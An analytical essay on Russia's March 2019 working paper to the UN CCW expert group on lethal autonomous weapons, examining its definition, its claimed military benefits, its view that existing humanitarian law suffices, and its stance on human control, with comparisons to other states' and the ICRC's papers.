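# Russia's 2019 UN working paper on the military benefits of lethal autonomous weapons

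## What is the 2019 paper, and what debate was it written for?

*Potential opportunities and limitations of military uses of lethal autonomous weapons systems* is a ten-paragraph working paper, dated 15 March 2019, that Russia submitted to a United Nations expert group in Geneva. A working paper sets out one state's views for a meeting and is not binding. The UN talks use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, for weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, although states disagree on the exact definition and Russia proposes its own in this paper. Russia argues that these weapons could do some military jobs better than human operators, that existing law already governs them, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

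The five-page document, CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.1, contains the Russian original followed by an unofficial English translation. Russia filed it under item 5, a broad item on the agenda for the session of 25–29 March 2019. UN Geneva's press notice, *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2019), lists five topics for the year: challenges to the law of armed conflict, the human element in the use of force, military applications, the characteristics of the weapons, and policy options. Judging by its title and content, the paper belongs under military applications, item 5(d). Delegations took up that item on the opening Monday, according to Reaching Critical Will's archive of the talks, *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2019).

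### The treaty and the expert group

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty that took effect in 1983 and had 125 parties at the time of the paper. Its main text contains only general provisions. The bans and restrictions are in separate protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon, so states can add a protocol without renegotiating the whole treaty.

CCW parties discussed autonomous weapons informally from 2014 to 2016, and in December 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to every party. It met for ten days in 2018 and recommended ten more for 2019. The parties gave it seven days, with five in March and two in August.

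The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) includes the group's mandate, which requires the group to work and adopt its report by consensus. A decision passes only if no state objects, so any state can block a recommendation to negotiate a treaty. Russia also cannot get its own definition adopted if another state objects.

Much of the argument turns on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. It puts three main demands on anyone who plans or carries out an attack:

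- Distinction: attackers must direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must take feasible steps to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

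All three depend on facts that can change between a weapon's launch and its strike. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), a report from the March session, records that the delegations had a guiding question on whether autonomy in a weapon's critical functions makes it harder for states and commanders to apply these rules.

In 2018 the group had affirmed ten guiding principles, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". Under these principles, IHL applies fully to all weapons systems, including LAWS. Humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines, and weapons must operate within a responsible chain of command. States must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, build in safeguards against hacking, theft and proliferation, and assess risks during design and testing. They should consider how the technology might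 help uphold IHL, and avoid describing machines as if they were people or hampering peaceful uses. In the last principle, the group called the CCW an appropriate forum that balances military necessity against humanitarian considerations.

States had agreed on these principles, but not on what to do next. The 2018 report lists four options: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, further work on how existing law applies in practice, and no further legal measures. Austria, Brazil and Chile had already proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. In its 2019 paper, Russia argued for the last option. It could draw on agreed language to do so, especially the principles on the full application of IHL and on technology that helps states comply with it.

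### The ten paragraphs in order

1. Russia recalls presentations at the August 2018 session on the advantages of highly automated weapons, and offers the paper as a contribution to that discussion.
2. Potential LAWS, Russia presumes, can outperform a human operator and make fewer errors, which would reduce unintended strikes on civilians.
3. Possible uses are destroying military facilities, guarding critical infrastructure such as nuclear power plants and dams, eliminating terrorist groups, and protecting civilians.
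4. Existing highly automated systems should not become a "special" category that needs immediate restrictions or bans.
5. The GGE should discuss only fully autonomous systems, which Russia defines here. Drones fall outside the definition.
6. Existing law applies in full and needs no modernizing. It rules out indiscriminate or disproportionate use and attacks on civilians, and a human planner decides whether and how to use the weapon.
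7. Human control is an important limit. An operator or a higher-level control system must be able to intervene, up to complete deactivation, but each state chooses the forms and methods.
8. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that obliges its parties to check the legality of new weapons, is a supplementary tool. Russia sees no need for a universal mandatory review mechanism. It would rather see more states join the Protocol and withdraw their reservations.
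9. Russia has a national system for checking prototypes during development and operation, including against Article 36.
10. The GGE should not ignore the benefits of LAWS for national security. Faithful implementation of existing law can address the concerns.

Russia uses "highly automated system" to mean existing weapons with automatic functions, which it says are not LAWS. In paragraph 6, however, it introduces restrictions on "highly automated weapons systems" and then words each of them as a rule about LAWS.

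The English translation also differs from the Russian in places. In paragraph 2, the Russian says that LAWS can be more effective than an operator and that they can "reduce the probability of errors". The English merges these into one stronger claim, that LAWS can be more efficient "by minimizing the error rate". The same paragraph in English has "civilian targets" where the Russian uses the ordinary legal term for civilian objects, which are by definition not lawful targets. In paragraph 8, the English refers to reservations that states made "after ratifying" Additional Protocol I, while the Russian says on ratification. These differences don't change Russia's position, but an argument that depends on the exact English wording may depend on the translator's choices.

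### What the definition covers

In paragraph 5, Russia defines fully autonomous systems as "unmanned technical means other than ordnance" that are intended for "combat and support missions" and carry them out "without any involvement of the operator".

The Russian word for *unmanned* literally means "crewless", so a vehicle with people aboard does not count, no matter how much of the fighting is automated. *Technical means* suggests a piece of equipment, such as a vehicle or a vessel, without specifying which functions it performs by itself.

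The phrase *other than ordnance* excludes munitions. The Russian word, *боеприпасы*, means ammunition or munitions, but the English "ordnance" can also include guns, which would make the exclusion wider than in the original.

The phrase *combat and support missions* is broad. The definition includes nothing about targets, force or lethality, so a crewless supply truck would meet it if no operator took part. Russia presumably relies on the phrase "lethal autonomous weapons systems" to exclude such vehicles.

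The phrase "without any involvement of the operator" narrows the class of weapons most, but Russia does not say which stage of an operation it refers to. If programming the mission or ordering the launch counts as involvement, no weapon qualifies, since under paragraph 6 a person always plans the mission. In paragraph 7, Russia also wants LAWS to allow for intervention by an operator or a higher-level control system, yet a weapon with an operator standing by arguably has an operator involved. The definition makes sense only if "involvement" means taking part in the task while the machine performs it, and even then, which weapons it covers depends largely on whether supervision counts.

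Russia also says it opposes any discussion of unmanned aerial vehicles, because it considers them a type of highly automated system. This exclusion applies regardless of what the operator does, so a drone that flew, searched and fired without an operator would meet the definition but still fall outside the talks.

Russia apparently excludes loitering munitions too, though it does not name them. *Chapter 7. Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament* (2024), from the Russian think tank PIR Center, describes them as drones with a built-in warhead that wait over an area until an operator or onboard sensors locate a target, and then attack it. They are therefore both munitions and aerial vehicles.

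The main rival approach defines an autonomous weapon by what it does. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), as PIR Center quotes it, counts "any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions", meaning one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Most of the weapons that people argue about meet one definition but not the other. Two of the examples below, the anti-tank shell and the counter-rocket system, come from delegations' presentations to the GGE in 2018.

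| System | Russia's 2019 definition | Select-and-attack definition |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that a pilot flies and fires remotely | Outside | Outside |
| Drone that finds and attacks targets by itself | Outside, because all drones are | Inside |
| Loitering munition that attacks on its own sensors' detection | Apparently outside, as a munition | Inside |
| Anti-tank shell whose submunitions search for a target | Outside, as a munition | Inside |
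| Counter-rocket system with a supervising operator | Outside, if supervision counts as involvement | Depends on whether it can fire without human intervention |
| Armed ground vehicle that fights with no operator | Inside | Inside |

The anti-tank shell is the clearest example of a weapon that picks its own target but that the GGE would have no reason to discuss under Russia's definition. A human chooses the target area, but after release the submunitions scan a patch 200 metres across and fire if they detect a target, and nobody can abort the attack. The shell had been in service for fifteen years when the GGE heard about it and had passed legal reviews in two states, so it may well be lawful.

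### Where the definition came from

In November 2017 Russia was mainly arguing that the subject of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) was too vague to regulate. Defense One's *Russia to the United Nations* (2017) quotes a Russian working paper from that month, which called "the lack of working samples" the main problem in the discussion and described humankind's understanding of LAWS as "rather approximate". The working paper also warned that nobody could clearly separate civilian from military work on the same technology. Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, told Defense One that this position seemed inconsistent with Russian companies' claims to be developing autonomous weapons. Sam Bendett, who studies the Russian military, read it more charitably, as a sign that the Russians were themselves unsure how AI-driven systems would function in battle.

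Five months later, in *Russia's Approaches to the Elaboration of a Working Definition and Basic Functions* (2018), Russia now said that the talks could hardly advance without a definition, and gave the one its Defence Ministry used. The ministry defined an autonomous weapons system as an unmanned piece of equipment, other than a munition, built for combat or support work, whether it ran by itself, was steered remotely by an operator, or combined the two. The definition therefore covered armed drones with remote pilots, even though Russia was already opposing any discussion of drones elsewhere in the same paper.

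Like the ministry's definition, the 2019 definition covers unmanned equipment, other than munitions, that performs combat and support tasks. It drops remote control and the mixed mode, leaving only full autonomy. But the ministry was classifying its own equipment, while the 2019 definition was a proposal for what the GGE should discuss.

The change also predates March 2019. Nearly identical wording appears, without a state's name, in a list of suggested characteristics annexed to the GGE's report of October 2018. It is missing from the corresponding list in the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), which covers the April meeting. The narrower version most likely entered the talks between April and October, probably at the August session, though neither list is presented as complete.

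Russia had said in April 2018 that it disliked the select-and-attack approach because it would cover "the already available highly automated war systems", so keeping existing weapons out was a stated aim.

### What the narrowing does

Definitions often determine what a legal rule covers, as the United States observed in *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017). Its example was the term "remotely-delivered mine" in one of the CCW protocols, which determines which mines a set of restrictions applies to. A treaty built on Russia's definition would apply to very little. Russia said in 2018 that no LAWS were in operation, and a developer could keep a future weapon out of the treaty by giving an operator a small part in the mission, whatever the machine did for the rest of it. Weapons outside the definition would still be subject to IHL, as Russia accepts in paragraph 6, but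 not to any new rules.

There is a reasonable case for a narrow definition. States already rely on automatic defences against rockets and missiles and will not agree to give them up, so talks that treat these weapons as suspect may make no progress. But a broad definition does not have to lead to a broad ban. PIR Center notes that supporters of the ICRC's approach see the inclusion of some existing weapons as an advantage, because states can then examine what makes those weapons acceptable. The line Russia wants is also hard to draw in practice. In its 2018 report, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts described autonomy as a spectrum, with different functions of the same weapon at different points on it.

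In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Law* (2021), Ivanov and Korzhenyak, writing with Ekaterina Lapikhina of the Russian Foreign Ministry, repeat Russia's definition almost word for word. Russia had said that the discussion should be limited to fully autonomous systems, but they write that it is already limited to them "according to the mandate of the Group". The mandate in the 2018 report contains no such limit. It refers to "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems" and leaves the term undefined.

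## What military benefits does Russia claim, and are they supported?

In paragraphs 2 to 4 of the 2019 paper, Russia argues that human operators make mistakes with weapons, and that their mental and physical state and their "ethical, religious or moral stance" affect what they do. Russia reasons that a machine has none of these weaknesses, so it could do the same job with fewer errors, strike military targets more accurately and hit fewer civilians by accident.

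Russia switches from one class of weapon to another in this argument. Its claim about operators' errors concerns "potential LAWS", but its claim about accuracy and civilians concerns "highly automated technology", and Russia says existing highly automated weapons are not LAWS. In paragraph 4 it adds that these existing weapons are already accurate and selective enough to comply with IHL. It gives no data for these claims and names no weapons. Its only evidence is a mention of presentations that the GGE heard in August 2018.

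Russia's four proposed uses vary a good deal in difficulty:

- Destroying military facilities: planners usually know where a fixed facility is, so the weapon mostly needs good navigation and guidance, which existing missiles already have.
- Guarding critical infrastructure: the owner can fence off the site and keep most civilians away, but the weapon still has to tell an attacker from a maintenance worker.
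- Eliminating terrorist groups: the weapon has to pick out people who may wear no uniform and live among civilians.
- Protecting civilians: this is a goal rather than a task, and Russia does not say what the weapon would do to achieve it.

By August 2018, Russia had expressed interest in using these weapons to neutralise terrorist threats and limit casualties, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Opposes Killer Robot Ban, Media Reports* (2018). People do make many mistakes in this kind of fighting. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the GGE, notes that commanders can misidentify civilians in good faith, particularly when armed groups hide among the population. Autonomous weapons would save lives if they made fewer mistakes, but Russia gives no reason to expect them to.

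### What the August 2018 presentations showed

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' 2018 report describes four systems that delegations presented that year. Two of them, a counter-rocket system and an underwater vessel with torpedoes, already appear in the group's summary of its April meeting, so the other two, an anti-tank shell and a naval mine-clearing system, were probably presented in August. This fits the speaker list in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018), which shows national presentations by Sweden and the United States on 28 August. Surber (2018), in *A call for more engaged technologists, and dialogue instead of monologues*, gives the title of Sweden's talk as "Sensor-fuzed munition: An autonomous weapon?"

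The Swedish example was almost certainly the shell whose submunitions use heat and radar sensors to search for a tank after release, and self-destruct if they find no target. The presenter argued that this precision gives the shell a smaller footprint than a traditional explosive warhead.

In the American system, a crewless surface vessel carries underwater vehicles that search for mines and identify them on their own. They send their data to the vessel, which launches a neutraliser that travels to the mine, checks the target and makes it inert. An operator on a mothership can abort the mission. *Autonomy in Mine Countermeasures* (2018), the United States' slides on the system, states that its aim was to show how autonomy can save time and protect people from indiscriminate threats.

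Both examples support the modest claim that automation can make some military tasks quicker or more precise. As the GGE's report describes them, neither included a comparison of the machine's errors with an operator's. Both machines also had an easier task than Russia's third use would involve, because civilians don't look like sea mines and few civilian objects resemble tanks. Neither example shows a role in fighting terrorism, although Russia said the August examples had done so. The counter-rocket system from April is a closer match for that claim.

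### From existing weapons to future ones

Russia made a similar claim about accuracy in April 2018, and its evidence had much the same limits. Its one example compared guided and unguided bombs aimed at the same target. Guidance does reduce misses, but in this example a person has already chosen the target. A fully autonomous weapon may also have to choose the target, and accurate guidance would not correct a wrong choice.

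Viacheslav Pshikhopov, a Russian robotics professor, told the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that same month that human error causes ten per cent of total losses in unmanned systems. He seems to have meant losses of the machines themselves. If so, the figure is weak evidence about harm to civilians, and other causes account for ninety per cent of the losses. The GGE reports that he also mentioned an American example in which software identified moving objects with fewer errors than people did. That is closer to what Russia needs to show, but recognising an object as a truck does not settle whether the truck is a lawful target.

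Even a low error rate can be misleading when civilians greatly outnumber fighters. Suppose that 1,000 vehicles pass through an area and 10 of them are military. Software that correctly flags all 10, but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the civilian vehicles, would produce about 30 targets, about 20 of them civilian. A claim about "minimizing the error rate" therefore means little without details of which errors are counted and in what surroundings.

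To fill this gap in the evidence, Russia would need trials in which people and machines assess the same scenes under the same conditions, including bad weather, decoys and jamming. Testers would have to count how often each mistakes a civilian for a target. The trials should also include operators with automated aids, since that is the realistic alternative to full autonomy. Developers could run much of this testing with the weapon's firing mechanism disabled, so the absence of working LAWS in 2019 was not a good excuse for having no data. Combat records would still be necessary later, because an enemy adapts in ways that testers may not anticipate.

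### How the American case differs

Like Russia, Britain and the United States made humanitarian arguments for autonomous weapons. At the March 2019 session, Britain argued that these weapons were likely to make more accurate decisions than people and to use less explosive force, according to *It's time to exercise human control over the CCW* (Acheson, 2019). The United States made the most detailed case, in working papers from 2018 and 2019.

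In the first, the United States lists five ways to reduce harm to civilians:

1. Munitions can destroy or deactivate themselves when they no longer serve their purpose.
2. Software can search surveillance video for signs of civilians.
3. Better modelling can predict the damage from an attack.
4. Automated targeting can make weapons more precise.
5. Robots and automatic defences can give soldiers more time before they have to return fire.

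It illustrates most of these with real weapons and cases. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The Small Diameter Bomb II, then under development, could search for and classify targets, and it weighed only about 200 pounds, which reduced the danger to anything nearby.

The second paper, the United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), came out thirteen days after Russia's. It distinguishes three situations. In the first, an operator picks a target, such as an enemy missile launcher, and the weapon's sensors help it reach that target. In the second, software assesses a possible target and a person weighs that assessment against other information. In the third, a commander activates a weapon, such as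 a system that shoots down incoming projectiles, without knowing what it will strike.

The American claims depend on how well the system performs. Relying on an automated assessment may be reasonable if it rarely mistakes civilian objects for military ones, other intelligence supports it and the decision is urgent, but not if the false-positive rate is significant, the context contradicts the assessment and there is time to check. A weapon that fired erratically at civilian objects would appear to be unlawful. Russia describes state checks on its prototypes elsewhere in its paper, but does not make the claimed benefits conditional on any measured result.

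The two governments also draw on existing weapons differently. The United States defines lethal autonomous weapons by their ability to select and attack targets, so a defence system already in service can count as an early example. Russia classes such systems separately but expects lethal autonomous weapons to share their advantages. The United States' *Review of potential military applications of related technologies* (2020) states that lessons from existing semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons could help address concerns about future ones.

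Russia mostly describes the human operator as a source of error, while American officials also describe the operator as someone whom automation can inform or rescue. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) gives the example of an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and then returns control to the pilot.

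The American case is also incomplete, since neither US working paper gives a measured false-positive rate for any weapon. The 2018 paper ends by moving from existing systems to "entirely new capabilities" that might protect civilians. For its most autonomous scenario, the 2019 US paper uses a fairly easy comparison, suggesting that a weapon able to target enemy forces entering an area could be more discriminate than a minefield or artillery fire. That is plausible, but Russia claims an advantage over a human operator, which is harder to demonstrate.

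### Objections and replies

Much of the disagreement in Geneva was about unpredictability. Knut Dörmann, the ICRC's chief legal officer, told the GGE in August 2018 that if a machine initiates an attack, people cannot be sure where, when or how it will strike. According to Surber, Christopher Korpela, a lieutenant colonel who taught at the US Military Academy, replied that such weapons would help armies adapt to uncertain surroundings and make more accurate decisions faster. Acheson (2018), in *A simple premise*, a report for a group that wants a ban, called this "not a widely held view", though that does not show Korpela was wrong.

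The technical experts' evidence was more useful. Gautam Shroff, chief scientist at Tata Consultancy Services, pointed out that deep learning systems that are otherwise very accurate make glaring errors with great confidence. A lower average error rate might therefore come with occasional mistakes that no person would make. Mary Cummings, a Duke University professor, thought that autonomous weapons could discriminate much better than people, whose reactions lag behind events, but only if engineers solved the existing problems with computer vision. ICRAC (2018), a group of scholars that campaigns on robotic weapons, said there was "absolutely no evidence" that the technology would be able to comply with IHL in future. Cummings's conditional view seems best supported by what was known in 2018. It gave Russia grounds to research autonomous weapons, but not to presume that they would discriminate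 better than people.

Several delegations also worried about biased data. In March 2019, Digital Watch recorded a warning that bias can enter an AI system at any stage of development. Acheson argued that drone operators had already killed civilians after reading too much into a person's sex, age, clothing or location, and that programmers could build the same assumptions into a weapon. Those cases also count against human control, since the operators were human. The American reply would be to test for such errors and correct them through software updates. Still, a bad rule in shared software affects every weapon that runs it until someone notices, not just the strikes that one biased operator takes part in.

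Speed raises a related problem. Liz O'Sullivan, a technology worker who spoke at a campaign event during the March session, said that people would be unable to predict or respond to machine decisions in real time. A counter-rocket system must react quickly, but its targets are projectiles. When a weapon might target people, speed removes the operator's time to notice a mistake. This is a problem for Russia, which also wants an operator or a higher-level control system to be able to intervene.

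Russia does not address the worry that these weapons would make it easier to resort to force, which the GGE's 2018 report lists as a risk. American officials argued that robots let soldiers hold their fire because fewer of them are exposed. That may be true in a firefight, but the worry is mainly that governments and commanders would order more attacks if they risked fewer of their own people. Greater accuracy per strike cannot settle the matter, because if a weapon halved civilian deaths per strike and its owner carried out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths would rise by half. Acheson predicted more violence overall, also without data, and neither prediction is reliable.

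The strangest part of Russia's argument is that it treats the operator's moral outlook as a source of harm that autonomous weapons could reduce. Read charitably, Russia means that hatred or religious prejudice can lead soldiers to harm civilians, which is true. But a moral outlook can also lead a soldier to refuse an unlawful order or hold fire because something looks wrong, and Russia does not distinguish between these cases. Campaigners for a ban put great weight on compassion. Surber doubted their argument because compassion is hardly at the forefront when one combatant kills another. Her point is weaker for civilians and for soldiers trying to surrender, where restraint matters most. A machine without a moral stance would prevent some crimes of passion, but it would also carry out a cruel order if its software allowed it.

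### Russian weapons in Ukraine

By 2026 the argument also covered a reported use of such a weapon. On 6 July a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays a New York Times report that relied on Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage. In an opinion piece, *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, Dubow (2026) writes that the drone had no connection to its operator and chose its own targets, and that this "may be" Russia's first such use.

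Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin computing module and readable object-recognition software in the wreckage. The claim that no person picked the target goes beyond this physical evidence and comes from Ukrainian officials and experts in the middle of a war. The strike shows that onboard targeting does not prevent all civilian deaths, but determining whether these drones make more or fewer mistakes than human pilots would require data on the number of flights, the intended targets and the results.

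Other reports describe less autonomy or rest on weaker evidence. *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* (Murdoch, 2026) cites a Ukrainian adviser who says that Geran attack drones can navigate by comparing the terrain with stored images. This automates the route but not the choice of target. *Autonomous long-range weapons of the Russian Federation* (Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026), by Ukrainian researchers, reports that Russia uses drones and missiles that lock on to targets automatically and keep homing after they lose contact with the operator. It attributes to Ukrainian intelligence the stronger claim that some of these weapons now search for and choose targets themselves.

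The same adviser, Serhii Beskrestnov, has said that Russian systems can recognise a soldier by the presence of a weapon, as the Russian state outlet RT (2026) reported in *Russia has long used such technologies*. If he is right, the method is a poor test of who may lawfully be attacked, because police officers and civilian guards also carry weapons, and a wounded soldier may still have a rifle nearby. Sputnik's *West Lags Behind Russia’s Next-Gen Model of Drone Warfare* (2026) reports that Russia's defence minister praised the efficiency of new AI-powered drone units, but efficiency in this sense does not measure civilian harm.

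These weapons also don't fit neatly into Russia's distinction between automated and autonomous systems, which classes every drone as automated. That label suits a drone that finishes an attack on a target its pilot chose, but not one that finds its own target. According to the Molfar study, developers can move such guidance systems from one platform to another, so two drones that look the same may leave very different decisions to the operator.

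## Why does Russia say existing law is enough, and what human control does it accept?

In paragraphs 6 to 10 of its 2019 paper, Russia argues that existing law already settles what counts as acceptable use of autonomous weapons. It says the restrictions in that law "do not need to be modernized or adapted", and that faithful implementation can deal with the remaining concerns. Russia (2024) made the same argument to the CCW's parties five years later.

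This argument conflates two claims, that IHL applies to autonomous weapons and that IHL is sufficient to govern them. Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty provision on weapons reviews, pointed out in its *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019) that no state had argued that IHL did not apply. Russia's position depends on the second claim, which many delegations in Geneva disputed.

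### Does the law that applies also suffice?

The argument that existing law is enough is stronger than Russia's brief version of it. IHL mostly regulates conduct rather than technology, so lawyers could apply it to guided missiles without a missile treaty. Its duties fall on people, and a commander may not use a weapon without good reason to think it will hit only lawful targets, however the weapon works. Even the ICRC (2019), which wants new limits, told the GGE in March that unsupervised, unpredictable weapons with no limits in time or space would almost certainly be unlawful already. A treaty against those weapons would largely repeat existing law, and a government that ignores that law may ignore the treaty too. Australia also argued in 2019 that states had no need for a specific ban "at this time" if they upheld their existing obligations, according to *Australia's Approach to AI Governance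 in Security and Defence* (2021).

The ICRC responded that existing rules limit autonomy but "do not provide all the answers". They require combatants to make judgements that depend on the situation, but they don't specify how closely a person must supervise a weapon, how long or how widely it may operate, or how much unpredictability is tolerable. One government might let a weapon search a town for a week while another allowed only an hour at sea, and faithful implementation wouldn't settle the disagreement because both could sincerely believe they were following the law.

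States used the CCW to ban blinding lasers even though IHL already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. They evidently thought that a general rule sometimes needs a specific one as well, which counts against Russia's argument that existing law is enough.

Russia's summary of the law also shows why more detail might help. In paragraph 6(b), Russia describes proportionality as a balance between "the military necessity and the damage caused", whereas the usual test concerns what an attacker could foresee and counts only harm to civilians. In paragraph 10, Russia adds that states need to examine "the modalities" for applying existing rules to LAWS. Russia thus concedes that some questions about application are open, but it concludes that implementing the rules will be enough.

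Russia's argument that existing law is enough works well against a ban on weapons with no human control, but is much weaker against a rule that specifies how much control is required.

### The Martens clause

Some objections to autonomous weapons would remain even if every strike complied with the rules on targeting. Delegations raised one on the opening day of the March session, when they stressed that LAWS must comply with the Martens clause, according to Digital Watch. The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under it, people in cases that treaties do not cover are still protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

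The ICRC used this idea to argue that ethical limits may go further than IHL's existing rules. It worried most about weapons that target people directly, because they remove human agency from the decision to kill and spread moral responsibility too thinly. Public conscience might therefore require limits on such weapons, or on their use near civilians.

Lawyers disagree about how far the Martens Clause restricts weapons. Some read it as making a weapon unlawful simply because it offends public conscience, while others think it only stops states from treating a gap in the treaties as permission. The weaker reading seems safer, since there is no agreed way to measure public conscience, and Russia had a fair point when it said in 2021 that humanity and conscience could not be the sole basis for restricting a weapon. But even the weaker reading is a problem for Russia's claim that existing law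 is sufficient. The clause is part of that law, and its drafters included it because they expected the law to have gaps.

### What paragraph 7 requires

Russia accepts human control of autonomous weapons and calls it "an important limiting factor". It asks that the control system of LAWS allow "intervention by a human operator or the upper-level control system" to change how the weapon operates or shut it down completely. But it leaves the "specific forms and methods" of control to each state, and so rejects a common standard.

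The "or" leaves room for a machine to do the controlling. An upper-level control system could be a command post staffed by officers, and the Russian term, *система управления*, can have that meaning in military writing. It could also be software that coordinates several weapons. Russia lists the system as an alternative to the human operator and does not require it to include a person, so a weapon that only another machine could stop would fit the wording. Russia may not have intended this, since the paragraph is about human control, but a state could use the text to defend this looser reading.

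The Russian original asks only that the control loop include the "possibility" of intervention, a word that the English translation drops. Nobody has to be watching the weapon. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a working paper that draws on experience with civilian robots, lists three things a supervisor needs:

- awareness of the situation
- enough time to intervene
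- a mechanism for doing so, such as a communication link or physical controls

Russia asks only for a mechanism for human control. The ICRC considers the ability to supervise and deactivate a weapon an "absolute minimum". It warns that supervisors may trust the machine too readily, lose track of events or feel less responsible for what it does.

The anti-tank shell that the GGE heard about in 2018 would fail paragraph 7's requirement, because nobody can abort its attack after release. So would a drone that nobody can contact in flight, as was reportedly the case with the one that exploded in Zaporizhzhia. But Russia's definition leaves out munitions and drones, so neither weapon has to meet the requirement.

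### An unmanned gun at a dam

Suppose an army at war installs an unmanned gun to guard a dam, one of the uses Russia proposes. The gun is neither a munition nor a drone, so Russia's definition can cover it. A colonel marks out a zone on the reservoir, sets the gun to operate from dusk to dawn, and allows it to fire at boats carrying armed people. One night a boat drifts into the zone, forty seconds from the dam, and the gun's software classifies the oar a passenger is holding as a rifle.

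| Decision | Under Russia's paper | What a rule on meaningful human control could add |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to use the gun, where and against what | The colonel decides (paragraph 6(c)) | The colonel must understand the gun and set limits tight enough to foresee what it will fire at |
| Whether this boat is a lawful target | Nobody decides; the software applies the colonel's settings (paragraph 5) | A person must approve the shot, or supervise closely enough to prevent it |
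| Whether to stop the gun | An operator or an upper-level system may do so (paragraph 7) | A trained person must have the information, the time and a working link |
| How strict these requirements are | Each state decides (paragraph 7) | All parties accept the same minimum |

Russia insists on only one human decision, and the colonel made it hours earlier, when he knew nothing about this boat. He can still be judged under existing law. If fishermen cross the reservoir every night, he should not have chosen those settings, but if the army had closed the water to civilians and tested the gun thoroughly, he may have acted lawfully. Russia could fairly cite this as evidence that the law works. Article 36's commentary raises a harder case, in which an army authorises its weapons to operate with so much freedom that a commander remains accountable for results he could not reasonably have foreseen.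 The army could punish him, but that would not show he had been in control.

What meaningful human control would require at the dam depends on which version states adopt. Moyes (2016) explains in *Key elements of meaningful human control* that Article 36 coined the phrase as "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Under that wording, somebody would have to judge the attack on this particular boat. A looser rule might let the gun fire by itself at incoming missiles but require a person's approval before it fired at people. The ICRC put two broad options to the GGE. States could require direct or remote control of all weapons, with specific exceptions, or they could require meaningful control of weapons with autonomous targeting, with specific prohibitions.

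Power stations, dams and bridges also need guarding in peacetime, when human rights law would govern the use of force instead of international humanitarian law (IHL). Human rights law allows guards to use lethal force in far fewer circumstances. Russia refers to "existing international law, including IHL", but every rule it lists comes from the law on armed conflict.

Whether the gun counts as autonomous also depends on whether supervision is "involvement of the operator" under Russia's definition. An operator might watch the gun all night with a stop switch in reach and never touch it. If watching counts as involvement, a gun could clearly satisfy both the definition and paragraph 7 only if an upper-level system supervised it with no operator involved, and it would be odd to call that human control. If watching doesn't count, the supervised anti-rocket defences that Russia wants to keep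 out of the talks would seem autonomous too.

### Control in the Australian, Japanese and Red Cross papers

Australia agreed with Russia that existing law is enough but described human control in much more detail. Its 2019 paper sets out a "system of control" with nine stages, from the legal framework and design, through testing, training and limits on use, to evaluation after the action. Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, explains the idea using a soldier's rifle. Before the soldier fires, a government has decided to buy the rifle, testers have checked its performance, and commanders have issued orders on when to shoot. Similarly, an autonomous weapon could strike lawfully with no human intervention after deployment, provided earlier controls kept it out of situations it could not assess. For example, designers could prevent the gun at the dam from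 firing in fog.

This supports Russia's view that humans can exercise control well before a weapon fires. But Sanders, a former Australian Army legal officer, sees two risks in the system. It mostly describes what a modern military already does, so officials could adopt it without changing anything. And because responsibility is spread across so many stages, each office may assume that another is ensuring legal compliance. She wants specific standards at each stage. Russia's paper also lacks such standards and describes the stages in less detail.

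Japan's *Possible outcome of 2019 Group of Governmental Experts and future actions* (2019), submitted a week after Russia's paper, starts from similar premises. Japan thought that autonomy could reduce human error and collateral damage, that new rules should cover only fully autonomous lethal weapons, and that states should not restrict the highly automated weapons already in use. Yet it called meaningful human control "indispensable" for lethal weapons, because without it states would struggle to assign responsibility or to correct errors and malfunctions. It also wanted operators to have enough information about their weapons. Japan considered it desirable in principle to have rules on fully autonomous weapons that lack such control, but did not think a binding treaty was immediately feasible, because states still disagreed about the terms. Russia could therefore have kept most of its views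 on military benefits and still accepted a shared principle of control.

The ICRC said the most about what control would involve in practice. It distinguished reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how it will perform in a particular circumstance). The gun at the dam might never malfunction, and the colonel might still be unable to say which boats it would fire at. Limits on the task, area, duration and surroundings make the consequences easier to predict. Even with such limits, the ICRC doubted that anyone could use autonomous weapons lawfully outside the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments.

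### Russia's objection to "meaningful"

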